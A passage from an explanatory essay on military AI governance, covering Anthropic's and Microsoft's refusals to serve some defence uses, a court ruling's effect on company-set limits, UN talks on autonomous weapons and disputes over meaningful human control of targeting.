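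The company's refusal, however, gave the public only weak protection. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its contracts. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Like General Xu, Anthropic could refuse to take part but couldn't prevent its replacement. In September 2025, Microsoft likewise cut off some services to Unit 8200 after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

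The Washington ruling could weaken this check further. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to train their models to refuse some orders and to write limits into government contracts. If the ruling stands, a company that does so risks losing its defence business, while one that promises obedience has an advantage. Even if Anthropic wins, the Department can still buy from whichever supplier sets the fewest limits. A rule binding both the government and every supplier would have to come from Congress or a treaty.

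### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The current group of government experts was instructed to agree on the elements of a possible agreement before a review conference scheduled for November 2026. Its drafts would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting where and how long they may operate.

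The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the group to finish its work, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties changed what many armies buy, but neither the United States nor Russia joined them.

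States also disagree about how much a human must do. Many want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which doesn't always mean that a person approves each target. Even a rule requiring that approval might achieve little, because an officer using Lavender with 20 seconds per name would satisfy it. A useful treaty would have to specify what the human must know and how long they must have to decide.

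It would also not cover a government's use of autonomous weapons against its own demonstrators, the use that matters most for the "biological gadgets" argument. The Geneva treaty applies to armed conflict, including civil war, but explicitly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that used the weapons this way would be subject to human rights law and would have to answer to its own courts and to any soldiers and officials it still needed.
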